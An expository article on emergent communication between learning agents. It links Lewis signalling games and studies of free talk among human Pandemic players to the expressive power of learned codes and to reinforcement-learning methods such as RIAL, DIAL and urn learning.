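# Emergent communication in cooperative games: conditional messages and the expressive power of learned languages

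## Cooperative games, free messaging and the question of expressive power

In emergent communication, artificial agents develop their own code by playing a game together. The designer gives them a channel and some symbols, and rewards them when the team does well. As Lazaridou and Baroni explain in their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the symbols have no meanings or rules of use at the start of training. Any meaning they acquire comes from play. Researchers study these codes partly because they may help explain how human language began, and partly because machines that work with each other or with people need a way to communicate.

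The codes that agents develop usually do one narrow job, while people use language for much more. Canaan, Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity*, made this comparison using cooperative board games. In Pandemic, players work together to contain four diseases, and in Flash Point they are firefighters in a collapsing building. Canaan and colleagues wrote that in such games, where players can say anything, "complex communication involving conditional logic and algorithm building can emerge". They considered it an open problem to design a scheme of comparable expressive power for people cooperating with AI or for AI systems cooperating with each other. They did not define expressive power, so part of the problem is deciding what would count as a solution.

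The evidence about talk comes from people, not artificial agents. Canaan and colleagues cite a 2012 printing of *Collaborative Strategic Board Games as a Site for Distributed Computational Thinking* (2011), by the education researchers Matthew Berland and Victor Lee. Berland and Lee recorded three small groups of first-year university students playing Pandemic for the first time, and encouraged them to talk freely. They used "conditional logic" to mean if-then-else reasoning about what would follow from a move or an event, and "algorithm building" to mean putting together a plan of action, ideally one the players could reuse when something unforeseen came up.

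Berland and Lee studied only Pandemic. Canaan and colleagues extended the claim to Flash Point, which is plausible because both games allow open talk. The students developed a way of reasoning together in English, which they already spoke, whereas agents in an emergent-communication experiment also have to develop the language. Canaan and colleagues also mentioned a much more limited artificial channel in Tiny Coop, a test environment where an agent can signal the direction in which it would like its partner to move next. People, by contrast, often talk about goals and how one goal depends on another rather than about single steps, as Canaan and colleagues observed.

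### Players, channels and messages

In a cooperative game, which Berland and Lee call "collaborative", all players share one payoff, so they win or lose together. Nobody gains by lying, and talk is useful because the players know different things. A private observation is something only one player sees, such as a hidden card. In the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) also count intentions as private information. This matters in Pandemic, where the disease markers are visible to everyone and much of a player's private information is what she plans to do next.

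A channel carries messages from one player to another and limits their symbols, length and timing. A protocol is the rule by which senders choose messages and receivers act on them. In an emergent-communication experiment, the designer fixes the channel and the agents have to learn a protocol.

Free messaging means that players can send messages without giving anything up and with no rule about content, though the channel may still limit length or vocabulary. Pandemic players may say whatever they like to one another. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, a player can communicate only by using one of a limited supply of hints, each of which gives the colour or the value of cards in someone else's hand. Some games, such as Magic Maze, fall in between. Its players may say anything, but only at certain moments, and because the game runs in real time, talking takes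 time they could use to carry out their plan.

### The smallest signalling game

The simplest model of a protocol is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Skyrms (2008) gives the full rules in *Signals*. A sender sees a state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and must act. In the smallest version, a fair coin determines which of two states holds, the sender has two signals, a and b, and the receiver has two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 otherwise.

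Each player has four fixed rules to choose from, which makes sixteen pairings. The table gives the team's expected payoff for each.

| Sender's rule | a → act 1, b → act 2 | a → act 2, b → act 1 | always act 1 | always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 → a, state 2 → b | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| state 1 → b, state 2 → a | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always a | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always b | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In the top left cell, the sender sends a in state 1 and b in state 2, and the receiver does act 1 after a and act 2 after b. The two states are equally likely and the team is right in both, so it earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Lewis called a perfect match of this kind a signalling system. If the receiver instead ignores the signal and always does act 1, the team is right only in state 1 and earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, whatever the sender does. Choosing the act by tossing a coin also earns ½. The channel therefore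 raises the team's expected payoff by ½, but only if both players use it.

Two cells earn 1, and nothing in the game favours either. If both players swap a and b in their rules, the payoff stays the same, which is why Skyrms treats the meaning of these signals as purely conventional. If only one player swaps them, the team earns 0, although the signal still fully reveals the state and determines the act. Skyrms points out that the receiver then does the wrong thing every time, even though the quantity of information is as high as it can be.

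If the sender always sends a and the receiver always does act 1, they score ½, and neither can improve the result by changing alone. Signalling the state doesn't help if the receiver ignores the message, and the receiver learns nothing from a message that is the same in both states. Agents can therefore keep these strategies indefinitely, even though they have a working channel.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis sees a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. On this account, a convention lasts because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others keep to it. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note, gives an everyday example of an arbitrary signal. Kate takes a pill at night if she happens to wake, and tips over the bottle to tell her later self that she has taken it. An upright bottle could just as well have meant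 "taken". The signal works because Kate still knows the rule when she wakes later, and a visitor who didn't know it would learn nothing about the pill from finding the bottle on its side.

The visitor lacks common ground, the knowledge and vocabulary that sender and receiver both have and both assume. Dafoe and colleagues argue that communication needs common ground even in the easiest setting, where players have identical interests and can send as much as they like, and that more complex messages need more of it. Kate's later self needs to know one rule, while a Pandemic player who hears a plan for the next three turns needs to know English, the rules of the game and roughly what her partner is trying to do.

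### Where the "if" sits

Even in the smallest signalling game, both players follow conditional rules. The sender's rule is "if the state is 1, send a", and the receiver's is "if the signal is a, do act 1". The signal itself has no conditional content, because a means just "state 1" or, equally, "do act 1". In any code that works, signals depend on states and acts depend on signals. So if an agent's signals vary with what it sees, that is evidence of communication but not of conditional messages.

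A conditional message includes the condition in its content. One of Berland and Lee's students warned that "if Milan gets one more, that means Istanbul gets one". The extra disease marker on Milan had not appeared and might never appear, but the warning links it to another possible event, and a listener can use that link to decide where to go now. An instruction such as "if Milan gets one more, fly there; otherwise stay" requires more of the listener, who has to remember it, watch for the event and then pick the right branch.

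Conditional instructions require a code to distinguish many more plans. With two acts and no contingencies, there are only two instructions. If the receiver will later see whether some event happens, there are four plans: do act 1 regardless, do act 2 regardless, do act 1 if the event happens and act 2 otherwise, or the reverse. With five acts and an event with three possible outcomes, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 plans. A code with a separate signal for every plan needs 125 signals, and its users have to learn each one. A code built from parts could express them all with three words for the outcomes, five for the acts and some way of pairing them.

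A conditional message can be a single symbol with no visible if-then structure. Two agents could settle on the symbol b for "act 1 if the event happens, otherwise act 2", much as a sports team gives a whole play a one-word name. An observer could discover this meaning only by checking what the receiver does under each outcome. The symbol would have if-then content, but it would not help the agents express another if-then plan, for which they would have to learn another symbol.

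Whether agents develop messages with meaningful parts depends a good deal on the task. They have no reason to develop a way to express "if", for example, in a game that doesn't require one. Much research uses the referential game, a signalling game in which the receiver must pick out the object that the sender saw. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) argues that simple referential games are unlikely to produce abstract language. It instead has agents communicate about whole sets of objects, or about a concept such as "red triangle" when each agent sees different examples, and then probes the resulting codes for logical operators.

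### Expressive power, bandwidth and success

Expressive power can be defined as the range of facts, plans and contingencies, including new ones, that a channel lets a sender convey to a receiver. It differs from bandwidth, which Dafoe and colleagues define as the amount of information a channel can carry in a given unit of time. Bandwidth limits expressive power. In Skyrms's example of three equally likely states, three acts and only two signals, no team can be right more than two times in three. Smoke signals and maritime flags, which are Dafoe and colleagues' examples, work for a small set of basic messages but not for negotiating a complex legal agreement. Higher bandwidth raises that limit but doesn't by itself make a channel more expressive. Links between servers in a data centre carry far more information per second than speech does, yet fixed machine protocols serve only the domains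 for which engineers wrote them.

Success at one task is also a poor guide to a language's expressive power. Lazaridou and Baroni discuss agents that had to tell apart pairs of photographs drawn from about 500 object categories. The agents might have invented a name for each category, but they could also have compared the average brightness of patches of the two pictures, which might require only two symbols. You could not have told from the score which method they used.

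Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) tested this experimentally in *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication*. They used 216 objects, each with three attributes that could take six values. One pair of agents played a referential game, in which the receiver chose between two candidates. Another pair played a reconstruction game, in which the receiver had to rebuild the whole object from the message. The researchers then trained new listeners on each language and tested those listeners in both games on objects held back from training. The listeners picked the right candidate equally well with either language (p = 0.74 for the difference over ten runs), but they were clearly better at rebuilding the object with the language from the reconstruction game (p of about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁴).

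Both languages used the same channel, with messages of three symbols from an alphabet of seven. That allows 343 different messages, more than enough for 216 objects, so the difference lay in how the agents had learned to use the channel. Guo and colleagues therefore call one language more expressive than another if listeners do at least as well with it in every game and strictly better in some. This ranking depends on which games are included, though. In both of theirs, the sender describes an object already in view, so a language that could also state a plan or a contingency would not rank higher for it.

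To test whether a language can express new meanings, *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020) uses a different measure, borrowed from older work. It is the number of meanings a learner can expect to express after observing only part of the language. A language that covers F features with V values each has V^F possible meanings. If every meaning has its own unanalysable signal, the learner can express only the meanings she has observed, so the expected number is V^F multiplied by the chance of having observed a given meaning. With three features of six values each, there are 216 meanings, and a chance of one half gives 108. If the language instead has a part for each feature value, the number she can express depends on how many of the eighteen values she has observed. Six well-chosen examples could show her all eighteen, and if she can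 work out which part goes with which value, she can then express all 216 meanings.

A language like that takes more effort to set up, which isn't always worthwhile. Dafoe and colleagues compare the signs that scuba divers use with American Sign Language. Divers agree on a small vocabulary in which each sign has one exact meaning, because a misunderstanding under water is dangerous and there isn't much to discuss. American Sign Language takes years to learn, allows ambiguity and has no fixed limit on what a signer can say. A team of agents with one narrow task has needs similar to the divers', so a small code may suit it best.

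In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues judged that emergent codes might work well between machines but typically lacked compositionality, meaning that a message's meaning comes from the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. They called common ground between people and machines "perhaps the greatest challenge". They wrote this before conversation with language models became common, and their remark about people and machines is now more dated than the one about emergent codes.

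Canaan and colleagues suggested measuring a communication scheme by comparing how well a team does with it and with another scheme, or none. In the smallest signalling game, that comparison gives a gain of ½, which is the most possible, so by this measure two symbols are as good as the whole of English. A team might also reach the top score in a much harder game with a few well-chosen signals, and the score would not show what happened when an unfamiliar contingency came up. Measuring expressive power by results therefore takes a range of games, including some in which a team does worse if it cannot send conditional messages.

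## What people say when they may talk freely: the Pandemic studies

Berland and Lee's evidence comes from just three games of Pandemic. All the players were people, though researchers have since built computer agents that play the game. Much of what the players said was about the rules or their consequences.

### The rules of Pandemic

In Pandemic, two to four players move pawns around a map of 48 cities and try to find cures for four diseases, each with its own colour. Coloured cubes on a city show how badly each disease has hit it. According to *Pandemic Rules*, the rulebook for the first edition of Matt Leacock's game, a turn has three parts. The player first takes four actions, such as moving to a neighbouring city, removing a cube or building a research station. She then draws two cards for her hand. Finally, she draws infection cards, two per turn at the start of the game, and adds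 a cube to each city they show.

No city can hold more than three cubes of one colour. If a player has to add a fourth, the city has an outbreak, and she puts one cube on every neighbouring city instead. A neighbour that already has three of that colour has an outbreak too, but no city can have two outbreaks in the same chain. The players win or lose together. They lose at the eighth outbreak or if they run out of cubes or cards, and they win once they have found all four cures. To find a cure, a player normally needs five cards of the disease's colour and has to be at a research station.

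Players know something about which cities are in danger. A used infection card goes to a discard pile, which anyone may look through, and its city cannot come up again until someone draws an Epidemic card. That player then takes the bottom card of the infection pile, puts three cubes on its city, adds the card to the discards, shuffles them and puts them all back on top of the pile. The next infections therefore hit cities that already have cubes.

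Suppose this happens on the first turn. The players infected nine cities before the game began, three of them with three cubes each, so the top ten cards are now those nine cities and the new one. The player is about to draw two of the ten. Unless someone has already removed a cube, four cities have three cubes, and each of the four has a 1 in 5 chance of coming up and starting an outbreak. An "if" is useful here because nobody knows which cards will come, but everyone can work out what each would do.

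In the normal game, players may not show each other their hands, but they may say which cards they hold. They therefore have to tell each other some facts as well as their plans.

### Three groups and five codes

Berland and Lee filmed three groups of students, called Alpha, Delta and Lambda, at a university in the American Mountain West. The students were aged 17 to 19 and new to this kind of game. Delta had four women, Lambda had four men, and Alpha had three or four men because one couldn't always come. The paper covers each group's first game, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Lambda produced 1,711 utterances, Alpha 1,286 and Delta 869.

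The researchers wanted to know whether a board game leads people to think like programmers. They watched the videos alongside the transcripts and labelled utterances with one or more of five codes.

| Code | What the players are doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional logic | Working out what would follow from a move or an event | The warning about Milan and Istanbul, which continues: if Istanbul already has three cubes, it infects its own neighbours |
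| Algorithm building | Putting together a plan of action | A player counts out a route through Tokyo that ends with giving a teammate a card he can use next turn |
| Debugging | Finding and correcting a mistake about the rules or a strategy | Alex thinks a rule may apply only during epidemics, Brad has been reading the rules and questions him, and Alex leaves the cards alone |
| Simulation | Acting out a plan to see how it would go | A player talks through flying to Essen and then dealing with an outbreak in London |
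| Distributed computation | Adding pieces of reasoning to one another's within a few seconds | L.J. suggests a card trade, Michael says it would break a rule, and L.J. agrees |

A player who was simulating sometimes moved a pawn from city to city without letting go of it, so the move didn't yet count.

Distributed computation was the most frequent code in every group. Simulation came second in Alpha, and debugging came second in Delta and Lambda, so conditional logic was present but ranked no higher than third in any group. Its exact frequency is hard to determine because Berland and Lee plotted the codes in five-minute intervals and gave no count for conditional logic in the text. The five codes together generally covered less than half of the talk. In the rest, players mostly agreed with each other, announced their moves or joked.

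The ranking may understate how much conditional reasoning players did, because the codes overlap. Berland and Lee point out that algorithms often contain conditionals, and they gave an utterance several codes when several fitted. Apostolellis illustrates the overlap in seminar slides on their paper. He changes "I could move here" to "if I moved here" in the plan for reaching Tokyo and asks whether the plan has now become conditional logic.

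The rewording adds an "if", but unlike the warning about Milan, the plan still doesn't depend on anything outside the player's control. He is counting his own actions, and he would take the same ones whatever card came up. Counting the word "if" would treat the plan and the warning alike, and would also miss conditional messages that don't use the word.

### The argument over Ho Chi Minh City

One such message changed a decision in the Alpha game. Aaron had just finished his turn, and John was next. Aaron held four yellow cards and needed a fifth to cure the yellow disease. CJ suggested that John build a research station so the group could cure yellow quickly, and Aaron liked the idea. In Berland and Lee's reconstruction of the plan, John would build the station and start removing yellow cubes, while Aaron would deal with some of the red ones and draw his missing card. The group would then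 have the cure in five player turns.

John was worried about the red disease. Ho Chi Minh City and Bangkok are neighbours, and each had three red cubes. At the end of his turn, John would draw infection cards. If one of them was Ho Chi Minh City, the outbreak would put one cube each on Jakarta, Manila and Hong Kong and set off a second outbreak in Bangkok. By Berland and Lee's count, this would add six red cubes in a single turn.

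John first said only that the group needed to stop the red disease, which didn't change the plan. Aaron offered to fly to Bangkok and take care of it himself, and started counting the actions he would need. John then explained his fear: "The next card is Ho Chi Minh, which means it's the fourth". He went on to discuss the neighbouring cities, and when Aaron again offered to deal with it, John answered, "No, I have to take care of it right now." Aaron's turn would come after the infection cards, and by then it might be too late. Aaron understood and agreed. CJ tried to speak but, by Berland and Lee's account, tacitly accepted the change.

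All the players could see the same cubes, and nobody disagreed that outbreaks were bad. John's shorter message pointed to the danger but didn't change the plan. A moment later he sent a longer one that added a chain of consequences and a deadline, and Aaron gave way. This is fairly good evidence that the added content mattered, but it is only one exchange, and Aaron may have given way partly because it was John's turn and John's decision.

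Taken literally, John's remark was a statement about which card was coming, since he didn't say "if". Berland and Lee read it as a hypothetical because the card could be next but didn't have to be. His friends could understand it that way because they knew how the infection pile worked. A listener who didn't know this might have taken the remark literally.

### Agreeing on a rule, and getting it wrong

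Debugging came second in two of the three groups, and the Lambda game gives an example. Two players can normally exchange a card only if both their pawns are in the city on that card. Michael's special ability let him give away any card, as long as he and the other player were in the same city. He explained this 22 minutes into the game, and Patrick asked several questions before establishing that the pawns still had to be together but could be in any city.

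About fifteen minutes later, Patrick asked L.J. for two black cards. Jackson objected that L.J. couldn't just hand them over, since he didn't have Michael's ability. Patrick conceded that he would have to be in Mumbai or Chennai, and Jackson concluded that Patrick could get only one of the two cards. Twenty minutes later, Patrick hoped to take a blue card from Michael on his own turn. Michael read out a written rule and said he could give cards only on his own turn, so Patrick had to put off curing the blue disease.

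The group was probably wrong on this last point. Michael's ability is that of a role called the Researcher, who can use it on any player's turn, according to *Pandemic Rules*. The players had questioned each other and checked a text, and they still agreed on a restriction that slowed them down. Talk like this makes it more likely that everyone is following the same rule, which a team needs in order to coordinate, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is correct.

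### From one city to every city

Berland and Lee also hoped that players would move beyond the immediate emergency and form reusable rules. They call reasoning about an immediate action local logic, as in "let's move to Chennai and cure the diseases there". Global logic applies beyond the case at hand, as when a player says that the group must treat cities when they have three cubes or risk an outbreak. They identified it by looking for expressions such as "every X", "all X such that Y" or "there exists some X". A remark about the game's rules could qualify, such as Alex's observation that another player could use an action "every time" to move him, so the label doesn't always mean that a player had found a strategy.

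Alpha used more global logic as the game went on (F = 5.355, p = .022), but the effect was small. A steady rise over time explains about 4% of the variation, calculated by dividing the regression sum of squares by the total in Berland and Lee's table (0.427 / 11.834 = 0.036).

These statements were probably rare. If each of the 145 cases in the table was scored 1 when it contained global logic and 0 when it didn't, the total sum of squares of 11.834 means that 13 cases contained it (13 × 132 / 145 = 11.834). The 145 cases all came from one conversation among the same few people, so they weren't independent, and the p-value probably makes the rise look more certain than it was.

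Lambda made one global statement in its first 500 utterances and nine in its next 500. The group spoke about 20 times a minute, so the first 500 utterances took about 25 minutes. All three groups spent the first 10 to 20 minutes reading the guidebook and working out the rules, so part of the increase may be because the players had started to play. Berland and Lee considered the numbers in Lambda and Delta too small for a meaningful test.

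The evidence that players generalise more with practice is therefore weak, but the transcripts clearly show that they sometimes generalise. They have good reason to, because without a word like "every", a player who wanted her team to treat any city with three cubes would need up to 48 separate instructions, one for each city.

### A piece that everyone controls

Berland returned to Pandemic with Sean Duncan, another games researcher, in work they presented in 2012. *Uncovering Play Through Collaboration and Computation In Tabletop Gaming* reports on eight groups with 23 players in all. Two groups played by the ordinary rules, and two could make notes. Two played a version with a changed theme, meant to teach them about disease. The last two had an extra piece on the board, the "ghost player", which everyone controlled together.

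The researchers expected notes to lead to more debugging of strategies, the disease theme to more debugging of rules, and the ghost player to more simulation. They changed their codes from the first study, splitting debugging into rules and strategy, adding abstraction and dropping distributed computation. They also marked whether a player had used a code during a turn, instead of coding every utterance, so the two studies' results can't be compared directly.

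The groups with the ghost player simulated a lot, as expected. They also did a lot of algorithm building and strategy debugging, which Duncan and Berland had not predicted. To find out why, the two researchers went back to those two games and looked at how players asked for help, gave it, accepted it or argued about it. On turns when the players moved the shared piece, these exchanges were all about strategy, not the rules, and a larger proportion of them were arguments.

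A likely reason is that the players must agree before a shared piece can move. A player can listen to advice about her own pawn and then move it as she likes without explaining her plan, but somebody has to state and defend a plan for the ghost player. The difference could also come from the groups themselves, since one had three players and the other had two. If the first explanation is right, how much people plan aloud depends on who controls each piece as well as on whether they may talk freely. A designer of games for artificial agents could vary that control too.

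### Larger samples, and the question of winning

Three groups, or even eight, are too few to say how people in general talk in cooperative games. A much larger collection now exists for Portal 2, in which two players solve physical puzzles by shooting linked doorways onto walls. Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing it for *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025). They collected about 24,500 utterances over almost eleven and a half hours, compared with 3,866 in under four hours for the three Pandemic groups.

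Their players also planned together and corrected misunderstandings. In one scene, a player gave an instruction without making clear which place it referred to, the partner asked, and the first player clarified. The pairs also had to find names for unfamiliar objects and sequences of moves. Pandemic players have less need to do this because every city's name is printed on the board.

Other researchers have also found it hard to sort such talk into categories. Tomlin and colleagues had four people label the function of the same 176 utterances. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 when they had only the text and 0.56 when they could also see and hear the game. Berland and Duncan's coders agreed more than 95% of the time, but high agreement doesn't show that the categories divide the talk usefully.

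A bigger gap in the Pandemic work is that no group played in silence, so we can't tell how much talking helped. *Communication increases cooperation among students* makes this comparison in a far simpler game. The researchers randomly assigned 127 pairs of students to talk or not to talk while they played 40 rounds of Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if they take the same risk together, but either can play safe alone. The students had to discover the payoffs as they played, and the pairs who could communicate cooperated more. However, a Stag Hunt player has only two options per round, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether complicated messages are useful.

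The Pandemic researchers also did not show that any kind of talk was associated with winning. In a different game, Portal 2, Wade, Kokkinakis and colleagues analysed 2,256 text messages from teams of strangers and found that teams that communicated more performed worse, even after allowing for their previous experience. Typing may have taken time away from the puzzles, or the teams that got stuck may have had more to discuss.

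The kind of message may matter more than the amount. *Pow-Wow* (2020) compares teammates' messages in Pommerman, a game of bombs and mazes, with how their matches ended. In successful games, players often suggested actions to their partner or said what they were doing. In ties, their coordination near the end was vaguer, as though a player had described an intention and hoped the partner would know what to do. This is also a correlation, and in a fast game a plain "go left" may be better than a conditional plan. Nobody has made the same comparison for the three Pandemic groups, so they might have done as well with simpler messages.

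### What a comparable channel would need

Berland and Lee's codes describe ways of thinking, and several of them could take place in one person's head. A channel has to let a player get the result across to someone else. Judging by what the players in these games said, that takes at least six functions:

- Reference, or picking out a particular city, card, player or move. Where the game supplies no name, as often in Portal 2, the players also need a way to agree on a new one.
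- Sequence. A Pandemic turn has four actions and their order matters. A plan for several players also has to say who acts when, which was the flaw in Aaron's offer to deal with the red disease.
- Conditionals, which link an event that may not happen to its consequences or to an action. The warning about Milan and Istanbul has one conditional inside another, so it isn't enough to have a fixed signal for each single "if".
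- Generalisation, as in "every city with three cubes". The rule has to cover cities that nobody has mentioned and turns that haven't come yet.
- Hypotheticals, which let players explore a situation that isn't real and compare plans before anyone commits to one. The listener has to know that the speaker is supposing something and not reporting it. An agent that took John's remark about the next card as a fact would have a false belief about the deck.
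- Repair, meaning that players can question a message, correct it or take it back. This requires a channel that works in both directions and messages that can be about earlier messages. Patrick needed it to find out what Michael's ability was, and with a one-way channel he could only have guessed.

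## How agents learn a code from shared reward

Unlike the Pandemic players, artificial agents with a free channel have to learn what to send and how to respond to what they receive, usually from the team's score alone.

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the outcome. The agent then becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward.

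### One round of learning

The smallest signalling game is enough to show the whole loop. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) pictures what the agents have learned as balls in urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked a and b. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked act 1 and act 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each sort, and a round might go like this:

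1. Observation: the sender sees state 1.
2. Message: it draws a ball at random from its urn for state 1, gets a, and sends a.
3. Action: the receiver draws from its urn for a and gets act 1.
4. Reward: act 1 is right, so both agents receive 1.
5. Update: each agent puts its ball back and adds another like it. After a wrong act, they would only have put the balls back.

The sender now sends a in state 1 with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers a with act 1 with probability 2/3. In state 1, the team's chance of success has risen from 1/2 to 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 61%. In state 2, it has fallen to 5/12, or about 42%, because the sender still sends a with probability 1/2 and the receiver now usually responds to it with act 1. Overall, the chance of success has risen from 50% to 51.4%.

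This gain is small, but later successes build on it. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), Argiento and colleagues showed that in the game with two states, two signals and two acts, this process eventually ends in a signalling system.

Agents that see images or play for hundreds of steps need neural networks instead of urns, but they learn through the same loop. In a common method called REINFORCE, the agent picks a message at random according to its current probabilities. It then makes that message more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. In Q-learning, the agent estimates how much reward each message will bring and usually sends the one with the highest estimate.

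### Reward alone, or gradients through the channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) compares learning from reward alone with a method that gives the sender much more feedback. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), a message is an action, and each agent learns which messages to send by Q-learning. In Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), the sender's network output feeds directly into the receiver's network during training. When the receiver misjudges the reward, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in the message would have reduced the error, and passes this correction, called a gradient, back through the channel to the sender.

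A small game from their paper shows the difference. Two agents each see a digit that is 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends one bit, and agent 2 then chooses between two actions. The right choice depends on both digits and earns 1, while the wrong one earns −1. Until agent 2 can interpret the bit, it is right half the time, so both messages earn agent 1 an average of 0 and the reward gives it no reason to prefer either. The gradient also depends on what agent 2 saw and did in that game, so the corrections don't average to zero.

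One of their tests was a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and puts him in a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, which carries one bit of information to the next prisoner in the room. He may also announce that every prisoner has been in the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong.

With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal protocol within 5,000 episodes. With four, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies, and RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents with no channel. DIAL learned fastest when all the agents used copies of the same network.

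In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to tell the other which digit it was, one bit at a time. Each agent received four bits before its final guess, which allows 16 possible messages for ten digits. DIAL with a shared network learned an optimal code, but RIAL failed to learn.

DIAL requires access to every agent's network during training. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues objected that this effectively treats several agents as one. The approach is reasonable when one company trains a team of robots in a simulator, but it can't be used with a human teammate because gradients can't be passed through a person. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) notes that researchers had evaluated RIAL and DIAL only with small numbers of agents. Some later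 systems learn whether to communicate and with whom, as well as what to send.

### How training handles discrete symbols

Gradients need messages that can change by small amounts, and there is nothing halfway between the symbols a and b. Foerster and colleagues avoided this problem by letting DIAL agents send real numbers during training. They added random noise to each number and mapped the result to the range from 0 to 1. After training, the agents sent 1 if the original number was above 0 and 0 otherwise. Because the noise hides small differences, the sender learns to use numbers far from 0, so converting them to 0 or 1 loses little information.

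With sampling, the symbols stay discrete throughout and no gradient has to cross the channel. The sender draws a symbol from its probabilities, and REINFORCE adjusts those probabilities using the reward. However, the sender's only feedback is how well the whole round went.

A method called Gumbel-softmax makes a smooth imitation of sampling. It adds random noise gᵢ to the logarithm of each symbol's probability pᵢ and divides by a "temperature" τ. Symbol i then gets the weight

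yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

If three symbols have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise is added, a temperature of 1 gives a blend of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first symbol has more than 99.99% of the weight. The message is then almost discrete but still changes smoothly enough to have a gradient.

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) trained the sender by sampling and the receiver by ordinary gradients, because earlier work had found this combination more robust. They thought Gumbel-softmax was unsuitable for agents with conflicting interests, since it would let the sender learn from gradients passed back through its opponent's network.

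### Why learning stalls

When agents learn from reward alone, a sender may send a useful message but earn no reward because the receiver responds wrongly. The sender then becomes less likely to send that message again. As in the smallest signalling game, each half of a protocol is useless without the other, so the agents have to discover both together. Eccles and colleagues call this a joint exploration problem.

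In the urn example, a slight accidental pattern was enough to start communication. Eccles and colleagues point out that this can fail when the receiver has a single best action without any message. Suppose state 1 occurs 70% of the time, so that without a message the receiver should always do act 1. The sender starts to use a for state 1 and b for state 2, but in each state it sends the right message only 60% of the time. The probability that the state is 1 and the message is b is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, while the probability that the state is 2 and the message is b is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Act 1 is still the better choice after b, so the receiver should ignore the message.

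The receiver gains by acting on messages only once the sender is right more than 70% of the time, so until then the sender gains nothing by becoming more accurate. Training often makes this worse, because designers add a reward bonus for random behaviour to keep agents exploring, and the bonus also makes messages more random.

Agents can also get stuck after they have begun to communicate. In a game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, where each state has one right act, the sender might use signal a in states 1 and 2, and choose b or c with equal probability in state 3. The receiver might then choose act 1 or 2 with equal probability after a, and act 3 after b or c. This is called partial pooling, because two states share a signal even though the agents have enough signals to tell all three apart.

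| Who changes | Change | Team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | (½ + ½ + 1) / 3 = 2/3 |
| Sender alone | Sends c in state 2 | (½ + 0 + 1) / 3 = ½ |
| Receiver alone | Does act 2 after c | (½ + ½ + ½) / 3 = ½ |
| Both | Use a, c and b for states 1, 2 and 3, with the matching acts | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 |

No other change by one agent raises the success rate above 2/3. After message a, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so the receiver can't be right more than half the time. If the sender uses b or c in either of those states, the receiver takes act 3, which is wrong. The agents would have to change together to reach a success rate of 1.

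*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* found that basic urn learning always approached a signalling system when there were two states, but could get trapped in pooling when there were more. Pooling was more likely when some states were more common than others. Pooling became rarer, and sometimes disappeared, when failures removed balls from the urns or when the learning rule included certain kinds of random mutation.

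Researchers are still working out when simple learning rules succeed, even in very small games. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) studies games with two types of sender, two signals and two acts. It groups the games by their equilibria and tests whether simple learning rules reach those equilibria from random starting points. Some of the games have more than one equilibrium, including a group modelled on job applicants who signal their ability to employers.

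### A sender that allows for the receiver's inference

Unequal payoffs make the traps worse. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) reports this effect in a signalling version of the "climbing game". In one of the game's three states, the best act earns only slightly more reward than an act that does less damage if the receiver has misjudged the state.

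Agents can get stuck using one signal for two states. Suppose that in state 2, act 2 earns a reward of 7 and act 3 earns 6, while in state 3, act 2 earns 0 and act 3 earns 5. If both states share a signal, act 3 earns 5.5 on average and act 2 only 3.5, so the receiver settles on act 3. The sender then has little reason to give the states different signals. Bhatt and Buro saw this pattern in many runs of ordinary Q-learning.

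Their remedy changes how the sender chooses a message. For each message, it calculates how probable its actual state would be to a receiver that knew the sender's habits, and it sends the message with the highest probability:

m* = argmaxₘ p(m | s) / Σₛ′ p(m | s′) p(s′).

The method gives an unused message a probability of 1, which prompts the sender to try it. In the three-state game above, suppose the sender has settled on b for state 3 and no longer uses c. In state 2, sending a would leave the receiver with even odds between two states, so the sender tries c instead. The receiver loses nothing by learning a new response to c, and the team can escape its ambiguous code.

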